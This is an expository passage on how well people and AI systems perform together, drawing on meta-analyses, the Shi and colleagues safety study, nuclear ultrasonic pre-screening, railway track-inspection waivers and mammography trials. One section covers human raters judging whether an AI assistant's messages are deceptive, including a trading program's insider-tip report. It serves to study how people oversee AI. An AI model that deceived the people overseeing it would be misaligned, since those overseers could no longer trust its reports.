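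Training of this kind can also go too far. In studies of a military aid for spotting targets, between 55% and 84% of people who had watched it make mistakes stopped using it when they should have kept using it. People are especially quick to give up on an aid that gets an easy case wrong. Training should therefore show failures that the algorithm tends to make, such as missing a crack on the far side of a weld, and should also show analysts how often it is right. Even then, learning that the algorithm misses cracks behind welds may not teach analysts what else it misses. In the laboratory, extra practice targets helped people find more targets of the same kind but no others.

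## Studies that compare people, algorithms and pairs across many tasks

In the 2022 airport experiment, screeners with an automated aid found more bombs in trays than unaided screeners did, but fewer than the aid did alone. That result is typical of experiments in many fields. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, to combine experiments that scored performance differently.

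| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, for creating text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where the human was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

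Inspection involves choosing between fixed options, as did the tasks behind about 85% of the results in the review, so the loss of 0.27 is the most relevant average. It doesn't reliably predict the result of any particular inspection, though, because the results varied far more than chance would explain.

### Which comparison to use

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the pair was 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. When the same researchers used bird photographs and an equally accurate AI, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, so the pair beat both members. Comparing the pair with the person alone and comparing it with its better member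 can give conflicting results only when the AI is stronger, because the two comparisons are the same when the person is the better member.

A pair should be compared with whatever would be used in its place. If the rules require a qualified analyst to make every decision, that is the analyst alone. An airport that could search every bag the software flags should test whether adding screeners improves on the software alone.

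In inspection, it may not be obvious whether the analyst or the algorithm is better. The analyst from the earlier examples finds 8 of the 10 defects among 10,000 items and raises about 500 false alarms, while the algorithm finds 9 and raises about 1,000. The algorithm is better only if a miss does more than about 500 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Comparing a pair with its better member is also slightly unfair to the pair, because luck helps decide which member scores higher. Suppose the person, the algorithm and the pair would each be right 75% of the time in the long run, and each judges a separate set of 100 items. The higher of the two members' scores will average about 77.4%, so the pair will appear more than 2 points worse on average. This effect can't explain much of the loss where the AI was clearly stronger, as with the hotel reviews.

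*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of a pair on a particular task and dataset. A pair could therefore achieve it on a mock-up with clear cracks but not on one with faint cracks.

### Why it matters who is stronger

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler reason. When the person is stronger than the AI, she already performs at the level the pair has to beat, so the AI's advice only has to correct a few of her errors. When the AI is stronger, she has to accept nearly all of its correct answers just to match it.

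The experiments in the review also differed in many other ways, whereas *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared people of different skill on a single visual task. Volunteers watched clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and judged whether the blood was flowing or stalled, first alone and then with advice from a simulated aid. Novices improved but remained less accurate than the aid, while the most skilled volunteers generally maintained or improved their accuracy. The effect of advice was least predictable for people about as accurate as the aid, helping some and hurting others. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

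Inkpen and colleagues used three versions of the aid, which were equally accurate but differed in their balance of misses and false alarms. A version that missed few stalls but raised many false alarms suited the volunteers, who were good at recognizing flowing vessels and so could reject the false alarms. The same balance would work less well for bare explosives, because airport screeners often could not tell them from harmless lumps.

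### A larger review of newer AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But only 171 of those results included a score for the AI alone, and in these the pair scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person and the AI working alone (0.20 without outlying experiments). Most of the evidence that AI helps people therefore comes from experiments that cannot show whether the AI would have done better alone.

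Pairs did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments of this kind, too few to tell. The newer result is still tentative because the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review. A second AI system made the same screening decision on 90% of the abstracts and 83% of the full papers.

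The update excludes simple classifiers and rule-based aids, so it leaves out much inspection software. It is still relevant here because it shows that human–AI pairs continue to perform worse than the better of the two alone when the AI is newer and more capable.

### People and models that fail on different items

Shi and colleagues, whose φ of 0.41 the theory section used as an example, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included deciding whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which answers to a factual question were true. Three raters judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer. The researchers chose tasks on which a trial model scored below 70%, so people had more room to help than on tasks that AI does well.

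The committees were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), while Sonnet was right and the committees wrong on 15.5% (the risk). Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy.

A second model would have been a less useful partner for Sonnet than the people were. The φ between Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60. On the 3,163 items held out for testing, Gemini and the committees were almost equally accurate, at 64.9% and 64.6%, but perfect selection between Sonnet and Gemini gives 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for Sonnet and the committees. Almost all of the 4-point difference arises because the committees' errors overlap less with Sonnet's than Gemini's do. In the experiments on everyday photographs, too, neural networks' errors overlapped more with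 each other's than with people's.

Part of the opportunity may not be real, however. On one group of household tasks, the committees correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees accepted. Among the safe instructions, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 that the committees refused, while the committees correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. A difference in criterion would produce this pattern if people were more willing than Sonnet to call an instruction unsafe.

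Two detectors that differ only in criterion appear complementary even if they have identical evidence. Suppose the usual analyst judges a set of images, half of which show defects, with her normal criterion and then with a neutral one, and the evidence looks the same to her both times. She is right 87.5% of the time with the first criterion and 89.3% with the second. Always picking the correct answer when her two answers differ would raise accuracy to 92.2%, but no real procedure could achieve that gain, because her second reading contains no new information.

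### Help that made people repeat the model's mistakes

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The table shows how accurate the committees were, depending on whether the model's own separate answer was right. (The percentages for items that the model got right follow from the published totals.)

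| Committees | Model right | Model wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, items split by Sonnet's answers | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's possible answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, items split by Gemini's answers | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

With help, people corrected about 40% fewer of the model's errors. This drop is close to the one in the invented example of automation bias with 100 defects, where the analyst made half as many corrections, so that example was plausible.

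Overall accuracy does not show this loss. Gemini's help raised people's accuracy by 2 points but lowered the accuracy of perfect selection between them and Gemini from 76.6% to 71.4%. On the held-out items, committees with Gemini's help scored 66.5%, nearly 2 points above both Gemini and the unaided committees. This meets the usual definition of complementarity, although Sonnet alone scored slightly higher, at 67.0%.

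Showing alternatives did little to protect people from wrong advice. On the deception task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the choices raters made from the list were correct. Raters could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its rationales may have persuaded them. In one case, a trading program told its manager about an insider tip. Three unaided raters correctly judged the message honest, while all three raters with Sonnet's help called it deceptive and were less confident than the unaided raters.

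The comparisons between people with and without help are observational. The researchers studied each kind of help separately, and it is unclear from the records whether they assigned raters at random. Only 11 people judged the household tasks unaided, while 43 did so with Gemini's help. But less able raters would probably do worse on every kind of item, whereas with help, accuracy rose where the model was right and fell where it was wrong.

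Errors in the answer key could exaggerate the drop. Shi and colleagues required the key to be at least 90% accurate, so the model may have been right on some items where the key was wrong. People who followed the model on these items would have been marked wrong. They found one apparent example, a transcript in which the suspicious behavior that the model described did occur.

### Choosing between answers afterward

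Shi and colleagues also tested rules for choosing between the human and model answers, such as taking the human answer when the model was unsure or taking whichever answer had higher confidence. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–model pairing, the rules scored an average of 0.3 points below the human or the model alone, whichever was better. This average is inflated in one respect, because the researchers scored each combination using whichever rule did best on the test items.

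It is harsh in another way, because the better source could be the committees on one dataset and the model on the next. When all the held-out items were pooled, the best rule for Sonnet and the unaided committees scored 68.0%, about 1 point above Sonnet alone. Perfect selection would have gained 12 points.

The rules failed mainly because the model's confidence only weakly predicted its errors. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one only 73% of the time (50% would be chance). Another measure of confidence was how often Sonnet repeated its answer over five attempts. On 39 unsafe household tasks that the committees judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so the rule kept that answer.

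### Better results from checking facts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success with a single task, checking whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. Their software searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. The software was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and groups of online raters were right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the software was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the software 60.5%. Giving those 280 sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, which may have inflated the gain, but a range of other cutoffs also raised accuracy.

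They then tested nine ways of helping people with the low-confidence sentences. Showing the software's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only method that clearly raised accuracy.

| Individual raters | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| With search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Seeing the evidence improved people's ratings when the software was right and did not worsen them when it was wrong. When people also saw the software's reasoning and verdict, they did even better on sentences it got right, but significantly worse than unaided raters on sentences it got wrong.

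The combined system reached 91.3% when more raters used the evidence. Some of the 2-point gain over unaided raters probably came from practice, because the unaided ratings were older and many of the same people could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters had improved enough to bring the combined system to 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the software's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate.

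Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, extended the approach to nine datasets, including science questions, long documents and signs of deception. (Jain led both this project and the larger one by Shi and colleagues.) The table compares the three studies when people worked unaided:

| | Fact-checking | Nine datasets | Eight safety datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
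| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| Human groups | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| Best result from choosing between them | 89.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% |

The gain of 0.4 points in the nine-dataset study is too small to distinguish from chance. Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, less than one question above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting the model's right answers. Where the model was wrong, people's accuracy did not fall as it did in Shi and colleagues' study. It rose by 5.3 points, though that could be chance.

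Splitting questions into smaller ones helped with long documents and factual searches, but not with spotting deception. The smaller questions the model generated tended to be about the subject of a conversation, such as gardening, instead of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Fact-checking was more favorable because people did better than the software on the items where it was unsure. In the nine-dataset study, unaided people did worse than the model on its low-confidence questions, so it made little sense to give them those questions. Jain and colleagues could also fit their cutoff to one task, while Shi and colleagues fitted their rules to several at once. The studies also differed in the help they gave people, since raw evidence leaves the judgment to the person and a list of answers does not. One result from the safety study supports the idea that the task matters. On that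 study's factual search questions, choosing between Sonnet and unaided people raised accuracy from Sonnet's 81.2% to as much as 86.2%, although there was almost no gain with Gemini.

### Applying these results to inspection

Inspection teams could copy the safety study's most useful measurement, which is how often people are right when the algorithm is wrong. To reliably detect a fall in this rate from 36% to 21%, a team would need about 140 readings with the algorithm's output and 140 without, all of flaws the algorithm missed, even if every reading were independent. Ten analysts could supply these by each reading the same 14 missed flaws with and without the output. But if the algorithm misses one flaw in ten, the team would need about 140 flaws to get 14 misses, more than twice the usual minimum for a probability-of-detection test.

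The size of the opportunity does not carry over to safety inspection. Shi and colleagues selected tasks that were hard for models, and when the committees and Sonnet disagreed, each was right about half the time. In the example with 10 defects among 10,000 items, the analyst and the algorithm disagree on about 1,400 items, of which fewer than three are defective. A confidence score that is only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones would mix those few defects with hundreds of false alarms.

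The raters also differed greatly from certified inspectors. They were paid online workers, and in the fact-checking study their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% with practice. A certified analyst is more likely than they were to outperform the algorithm, and in the 2024 review, pairs usually gained when the human was the stronger member. But advice may also reduce her accuracy more if it replaces judgments that would have been right.

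The fact-checking results support showing analysts evidence without a verdict. The quotations gave fact-checkers information they didn't have. For an ultrasonic analyst, the nearest equivalent is probably earlier scans of the same weld, provided the software retrieves them for every weld, not just those it flags.

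## Results from pairs in use: nuclear plants, railways and cancer screening

Nuclear plants, railways and breast-screening services already use people and machines together, in different ways. In nuclear plants, an algorithm pre-screens ultrasonic data. On US railways, machines and inspectors look for partly different defects. In breast screening, software helps decide how many radiologists read a mammogram, or flags a mammogram for reconsideration after a radiologist has passed it. Only breast screening has large trials that also counted missed cancers.

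### A field trial on 78 reactor penetrations

*AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections*, a 2022 brief from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes a field trial of EPRI's pre-screening algorithm. A US utility let EPRI's analysts and their software contractor read the data from a reactor lid during an ordinary outage. The utility's regular inspection vendor read the same data in the usual way, and the two teams worked independently.

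EPRI's team began with recordings from the previous outage. The algorithm flagged about 5% of the data, and the analysis took four hours. The analyst estimated that it would have taken nearly three days without the tool. A harmless feature at the end of the tubes kept triggering flags, so the team retrained the algorithm on site with three of the old files. The flagged share fell to 2%, and a check on benchmark data showed that the algorithm still detected flaws.

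The team then used the retrained algorithm on new data from 78 penetrations. It again flagged about 2%, or 463 feet of a 4.4-mile recording. The analysis took about four minutes per penetration, or five hours in all, even though the team wrote down the reason for every flag. Echoes from the weld boundary and mechanical marks caused about 56% of the flags, and EPRI considers those worth an expert's attention. About 13% had no identifiable cause.

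EPRI reports that its team got the same results as the vendor. The time saving is convincing, but the evidence on detection is much weaker because EPRI does not give the number of flaws in the lid. If there were five, as at Shearon Harris in 2012, a team that found all five could still have a true hit rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. The results would also match if both teams missed the same faint crack.

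### Recordings in which analysts had missed flaws

EPRI also ran the algorithm on old recordings from a US plant where analysts had overlooked or misread inner-surface flaws in several consecutive inspections. The algorithm flagged 13% of the data, including every flawed region in every inspection. EPRI attributes this high share to an inspection setup that was uncommon in the training data.

EPRI doesn't name the plant, but the description fits Palisades, where analysts repeatedly mistook a crack's echo for a feature of the tube's shape. If it was Palisades, the run doesn't show whether a flag would have led them to report the crack. The flag would have drawn their attention back to the region without telling them what it was, and most of the other flagged regions would have been harmless. To find out, EPRI would need to give the flagged recordings to analysts who did not know the case.

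| Data | Share flagged | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings with missed flaws | 13% | Every flawed region flagged |
| New lid before service, 65 penetrations | Under 1% | No flaws to find |
| Field trial, 78 penetrations | 2% after retraining | Same results as the vendor |
| Mock-ups | 13% to 59% | Every flawed region flagged |

The mock-ups are the best evidence on detection, because their flaws are known. EPRI used more than five times as much data as a standard qualification requires. The shares flagged are high because the specimens are crowded with flaws. All the original flaws in the training data ran along the tube, so the developers used software to create flaws running around it. In the mock-ups, the algorithm flagged flaws running in both directions.

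### Approval and use at Ringhals

The Ringhals plant in Sweden was the first to use such a system in a formally qualified inspection, on June 3, 2025, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT). EPRI and the Finnish company Trueflaw developed the system. The company Wesdyne carried out the inspection, and the Swedish Qualification Centre approved the method.

The approval process had an open stage, with specimens the inspectors could study beforehand, and a blind stage. According to EPRI Journal, the algorithm had to flag every flaw in the blind specimens before any analyst could begin, and it did. The analysts then took their own test with the flags and the complete data, and all passed. The article doesn't report how many would have passed without the algorithm.

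EPRI helped develop the tool, supplied the mock-ups (Ringhals had none) and published the fullest account of the results. The Swedish body provided an important safeguard by reviewing the mock-ups and making its own decision. But results from mock-ups apply best to flaws like those in the mock-ups, and the developers had trained the algorithm partly on other mock-ups.

After qualification, the developers froze the algorithm so it always gives the same output for the same data. Otherwise, the version in use could come to differ from the approved one. But freezing prevents the kind of retraining that cut the flags from 5% to 2% in the US trial. Staff at a plant with an unusual tube end would have to review the extra flags or repeat the qualification.

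The utility Vattenfall used the system in two consecutive outages. At first the analysts didn't trust it and read all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything, and in the second outage they relied on it from the start.

Analysts could learn little about rare misses from reading all the data for a few days. Suppose the algorithm misses one crack in ten and the lid has five cracks. It would still flag all five 59% of the time, so the analysts would probably see no misses. If the lid had no cracks, they would see no misses however bad the algorithm was. EPRI Journal doesn't report how many cracks either lid had. The number of misses in service is therefore unknown, and will stay so as long as analysts read only the flagged data.

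EPRI's 2022 brief also suggested a use that needs no approval. The vendor reads all the data as before, and the utility runs the algorithm on the same recordings to check the vendor's work. If the algorithm missed a crack, the risk of overlooking it would be no higher than it is now. If it flagged one the vendor had missed, as happened at Shearon Harris, the utility might find the error during the outage instead of a year later. But the vendor would save no time, and Vattenfall wanted to shorten its outage.

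### What machines and inspectors find on railway track

On railways, the person and the machine mostly examine different things. A track geometry measurement system uses optical and inertial sensors on a rail vehicle to measure the position of the rails:

- gage, the distance between the rails
- crosslevel, the difference in height between them
- warp, how much that difference changes along the track
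- alignment, how far a rail deviates sideways
- profile, how far it deviates up or down

Some track inspection systems need a crew, while others ride unattended on ordinary freight trains and measure the track under the train's weight. Software compares the measurements with federal limits, which depend on the track's class and therefore on the permitted speed.

Inspectors ride over the track in a road-rail truck or walk along it, looking for decayed ties, loose fasteners, damaged joints, shifting ballast and blocked drains. They also examine switches and frogs (the parts where one rail crosses another). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), a report to Congress, concludes that no combination of available technologies can detect every defect covered by the safety rules. In a proposed rule, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) said that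 geometry systems detect small changes quickly and accurately but are not a substitute for visual inspection.

TTD's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), a policy statement by a federation of transport unions, puts the share of defect types that automated inspection can detect at 26%. SMART-TD (2025), a union, refers to 27 types and a share of about 27%. Seven types out of 27 would be 26%. A union publication quoted in Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) instead gives 26% as the share of all track defects. That is a different claim, because the machine might detect most defects or very few, depending on how common the detectable types are.

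Visual and machine inspections at the freight railway CSX found different kinds of defects in April 2026, before the company began reducing visual inspections. Inspectors found 252 defects, none of them geometry defects, over 56,989 miles of inspection. Machines found 60 geometry defects over 26,730 miles. The figures come from a summary by the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), which represents track workers.

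When inspectors went to verify the defects the machines had reported, they could not find 33% of them. Some were probably false alarms, but others may have been real defects that appear only under the weight of a train.

Machines and people inspecting track cannot check most of each other's work, as on a production line where machines measure and people look for blemishes. Reducing either kind of inspection therefore leaves some defects on the track for longer.

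### The terms of the 2025 waiver

Federal rules require visual inspections twice a week on many of the faster main lines. In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, asked for an exemption for its members (Gordon, 2025, *TGMS Waiver Petition*). On December 5, 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration granted part of the request under stricter conditions (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025, docket FRA-2025-0059).

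| | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Geometry measurement | At least monthly | At least monthly |
| Limit on geometry defects | 4.0 per 100 miles | 2.0 per 100 miles |
| Limit on serious geometry defects | 0.2 per 100 miles | 0.1 per 100 miles |
| Return to normal visual inspections | After two months over a limit | The week after exceeding a limit |
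| Time to act on ordinary defects | 72 hours from the test | 24 hours from notification |
| Time to act on serious defects | 48 hours from the test | Immediately on notification |

A serious defect here is one that would require lowering the track by two or more classes. Notification happens once a qualified employee has reviewed the machine's data, so the time limits in the last column start later than those the railways proposed. The agency requires this review to be prompt but does not specify a number of hours. The railway must also verify every defect in the field.

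The waiver lasts five years and is open to all railways, including commuter lines. Railways must send the agency monthly reports and notify it within 24 hours of any derailment on the track concerned. The agency can pause the waiver for any railway. The waiver's limits on defects match those the agency had already set for BNSF, which has operated under its own waiver since 2021.

The limits count only geometry defects. With fewer visual inspections, the defects most likely to go unnoticed are decayed ties and loose bolts, which won't count toward either limit until the rails have moved. The harm that the unions fear could therefore fail to trigger the automatic return to twice-weekly inspections, and the agency would have to notice it from the railways' reports, its own inspections or derailments.

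How much harm a longer interval does depends on how quickly defects become dangerous. If an inspector finds a given defect with probability *h* on each visit, and the visits are independent, the average time to detection is

average wait = interval × (1/*h* − 1/2)

With *h* at 50%, a defect waits about 5 days under twice-weekly inspection, 10.5 days under weekly inspection, and 23 days under the twice-monthly schedule that the railways requested. Gordon argues that the defects that geometry systems can't detect develop slowly. An extra five days would hardly matter for a tie that decays over years, but could matter a lot for a joint that fails within a week. The petition contains no data on how fast these defects develop.

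### The industry's evidence for fewer visual inspections

Six large railways ran test programs between 2018 and 2022. Gordon reports that geometry defects on the track covered by these programs and BNSF's waiver fell 92%, from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles. In a FreightWaves opinion column, a spokesman for the trade group puts the reduction at 90% "in some cases", and GoRail (2025), an advocacy brief, gives a figure of over 90% in some instances.

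These are the industry's own claims, and they cover only geometry defects. The petition compares the same track before and during the programs, with no control group. The track also started out with fewer defects than the industry average of 5.91 per 100 miles.

Part of the drop would be expected from more frequent testing alone. If defects appear at a constant rate and crews repair them all after each test, switching from yearly to monthly tests means each test finds 92% fewer defects, although just as many appear each year. The petition does not give the earlier testing frequency for this comparison. The track is still safer, because each defect lasts for less time, but this benefit comes from testing more often and does not depend on reducing visual inspections. TTD points out that the law already lets railways run these machines as often as they like.

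Railways have to try less frequent human inspections to show that they are enough. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, several railways never went below the legal minimum inspection frequency during the tests, and CSX did not attempt to. *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press story in The Hill, reports the railways' claim that safety improved in BNSF's and Norfolk Southern's tests even when visual inspections fell to twice a month.

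According to Railway Supply's *Automated railroad track inspections reshape safety rules*, Norfolk Southern also reported improvements in areas the machines can't detect. Inspectors with fewer routine patrols might have had more time for switches, but other maintenance could have produced the same improvements. The agency denied Norfolk Southern a similar waiver in 2022.

A working group of the agency's safety advisory committee met 11 times to review the test programs but did not reach a consensus. The agency concluded that more geometry measurement could improve safety. It said it still needed data on the trade group's other claims (earlier detection and repair, fewer injuries to inspectors and greater efficiency), but the waiver makes measuring those benefits optional.

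### Conflicting counts and early results

Gordon quotes a court opinion saying that BNSF's automated inspections found 200 defects for every one found visually. In the first month of reports under the new waiver, however, inspectors found about 3,573 defects and machines about 454, a ratio of 7.9 to 1, according to the count in *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), from the union BMWED.

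Both ratios can be correct if they cover different kinds of defect. In the CSX figures, people found 252 defects and machines found 60, but all 60 were geometry defects, and people found none of that kind. Neither ratio measures the hit rate or how dangerous the defects were. BMWED also argues that machines did not detect defects earlier, because inspectors kept finding them after a machine had passed. That would be a fair criticism if these were geometry defects, but geometry systems don't look for other kinds, such as decayed ties.

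The Joplin derailment illustrates why track needs both human and automated inspection. Senators cited the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the derailment in their letter opposing the waiver. As quoted by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025), the board said that automated inspections miss hazards that people can detect and should not replace a physical examination. But the board also found that a locomotive with monitoring equipment could have identified the problem on the day.

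The other was a commuter-train derailment in Toronto in February 2026, where screws across nine ties were loose, missing or degraded and the rail had shifted about 3.5 centimeters. CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026) describes the investigation published by the transit agency, Metrolinx. The investigation found that visual inspection could not reliably determine how firmly the screws held, and that testing track geometry yearly made it hard to spot deterioration between tests. So a person can look at a fastener, which BMWED says is among the things inspectors evaluate, and not be able to tell that it is failing. This supports measuring geometry more often, but not reducing visual inspections.

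BNSF and Union Pacific were the first to report under the new waiver. The union BMWED says BNSF left more than 1,000 miles untested in the first month and Union Pacific more than 100. In a separate statement, it objects that some of Union Pacific's records list defects at places with no clearly documented inspection. Three Union Pacific routes exceeded the limit for serious geometry defects, so under the waiver they should return to normal visual inspections. The union also counts three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver track in just over a month, but it gives neither their causes nor the usual number on those lines, so the count is not evidence that fewer inspections caused derailments.

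CSX planned to start rolling out automated track inspection on July 1, 2026, on more than 3,000 route miles, using nine unattended boxcars, two geometry cars and one locomotive-based system. Burns (2026), in *FRA Expands Automated Track Inspection Tests as CSX Begins July 2026 Rollout*, reports that the rollout has begun.

The waiver took effect for Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, on August 2. Trains derailed just west of Altoona four times in 2026, twice before the waiver applied there and again on August 11 and October 23. The railway told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated inspections only as a supplement. If that is right, none of the four derailments can be blamed on the waiver.

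### Breast-screening trials with a count of the misses

In much of Europe, two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram. Screening finds around five or six cancers per 1,000 women, and registries record many of those it misses. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next appointment. Some were visible on the mammogram, while others grew later.

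The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores and, for the higher ones, marks on suspicious areas.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the detection results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

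| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI-supported group did 44% fewer readings and detected 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The extra detections therefore reflect greater sensitivity, not just a looser criterion.

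The result for interval cancers is more modest. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers showed, as they had set out to do, that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, but they did not show that it was lower.

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers (53 of the 76) were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue rather than staying in the milk ducts.

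Randomization should have given the two groups nearly equal numbers of cancers. If it did, the standard readers found about 63% of the cancers in their group, rather than 73.8%. The higher figure excludes many cancers they missed, which had not come to light after two years. Even estimates based on a cancer registry can therefore overstate a detector's sensitivity.

The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomized. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered more than 460,000 women, about 260,700 of whom had mammograms read with AI support. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI.

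The software labeled some mammograms as normal. It also had a safety net. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed the suspicious area so the radiologist could reconsider.

Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6% after adjustment. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The safety net led radiologists to about 200 of the roughly 1,750 cancers found in the AI group, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, the two groups of mammograms may have differed in ways that the adjustment did not remove. The 2025 paper had no interval cancer results, so it does not show how many cancers radiologists missed.

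In both studies, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so a radiologist could still find a cancer that the software scored as low-risk. The results therefore support using AI in place of some second readings, or as a check on a person's first judgment, but they don't test the arrangement at Ringhals, where analysts may never look at the unflagged data.

### Why earlier computer aids did worse

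US regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammography in 1998, and clinics adopted it quickly after Medicare began paying extra for it. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) examined about 429,000 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study. At those seven, the hit rate rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a change that could be due to chance, while the false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8%.

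These rates give a d′ of about 2.15 before the software and 2.13 after it. Radiologists reported more findings overall without getting better at telling cancers from harmless tissue. The increase in cancers found was tiny and may not have been real. If it was, radiologists recalled roughly 600 more healthy women for each extra cancer.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied newer digital mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Across about 626,000 examinations, the hit rate was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways also had a lower hit rate with the software, so differences between radiologists can't fully explain the lack of benefit. This fits automation bias, although the radiologists may have used the software at different clinics or on different patients.

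| Study | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with the aid | Healthy women recalled, without and with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues | 4.15 and 4.20 | 9.8% and 12.8% |
| Lehman and colleagues | 4.1 and 4.1 | 8.6% and 8.4% |
| MASAI | 5.0 and 6.4 | 1.5% and 1.5% |
| PRAIM | 5.7 and 6.7 | 3.3% and 3.1% |

The software had changed a great deal by the time of the European studies. The early programs looked for features that engineers had specified, such as clusters of bright specks, and they marked harmless spots on a large share of mammograms. Because there were only about five cancers per 1,000 women, false marks outnumbered true ones by hundreds to one, and radiologists had good reason to dismiss most marks. The newer networks, trained on large collections of mammograms, separate cancers from normal tissue much better.

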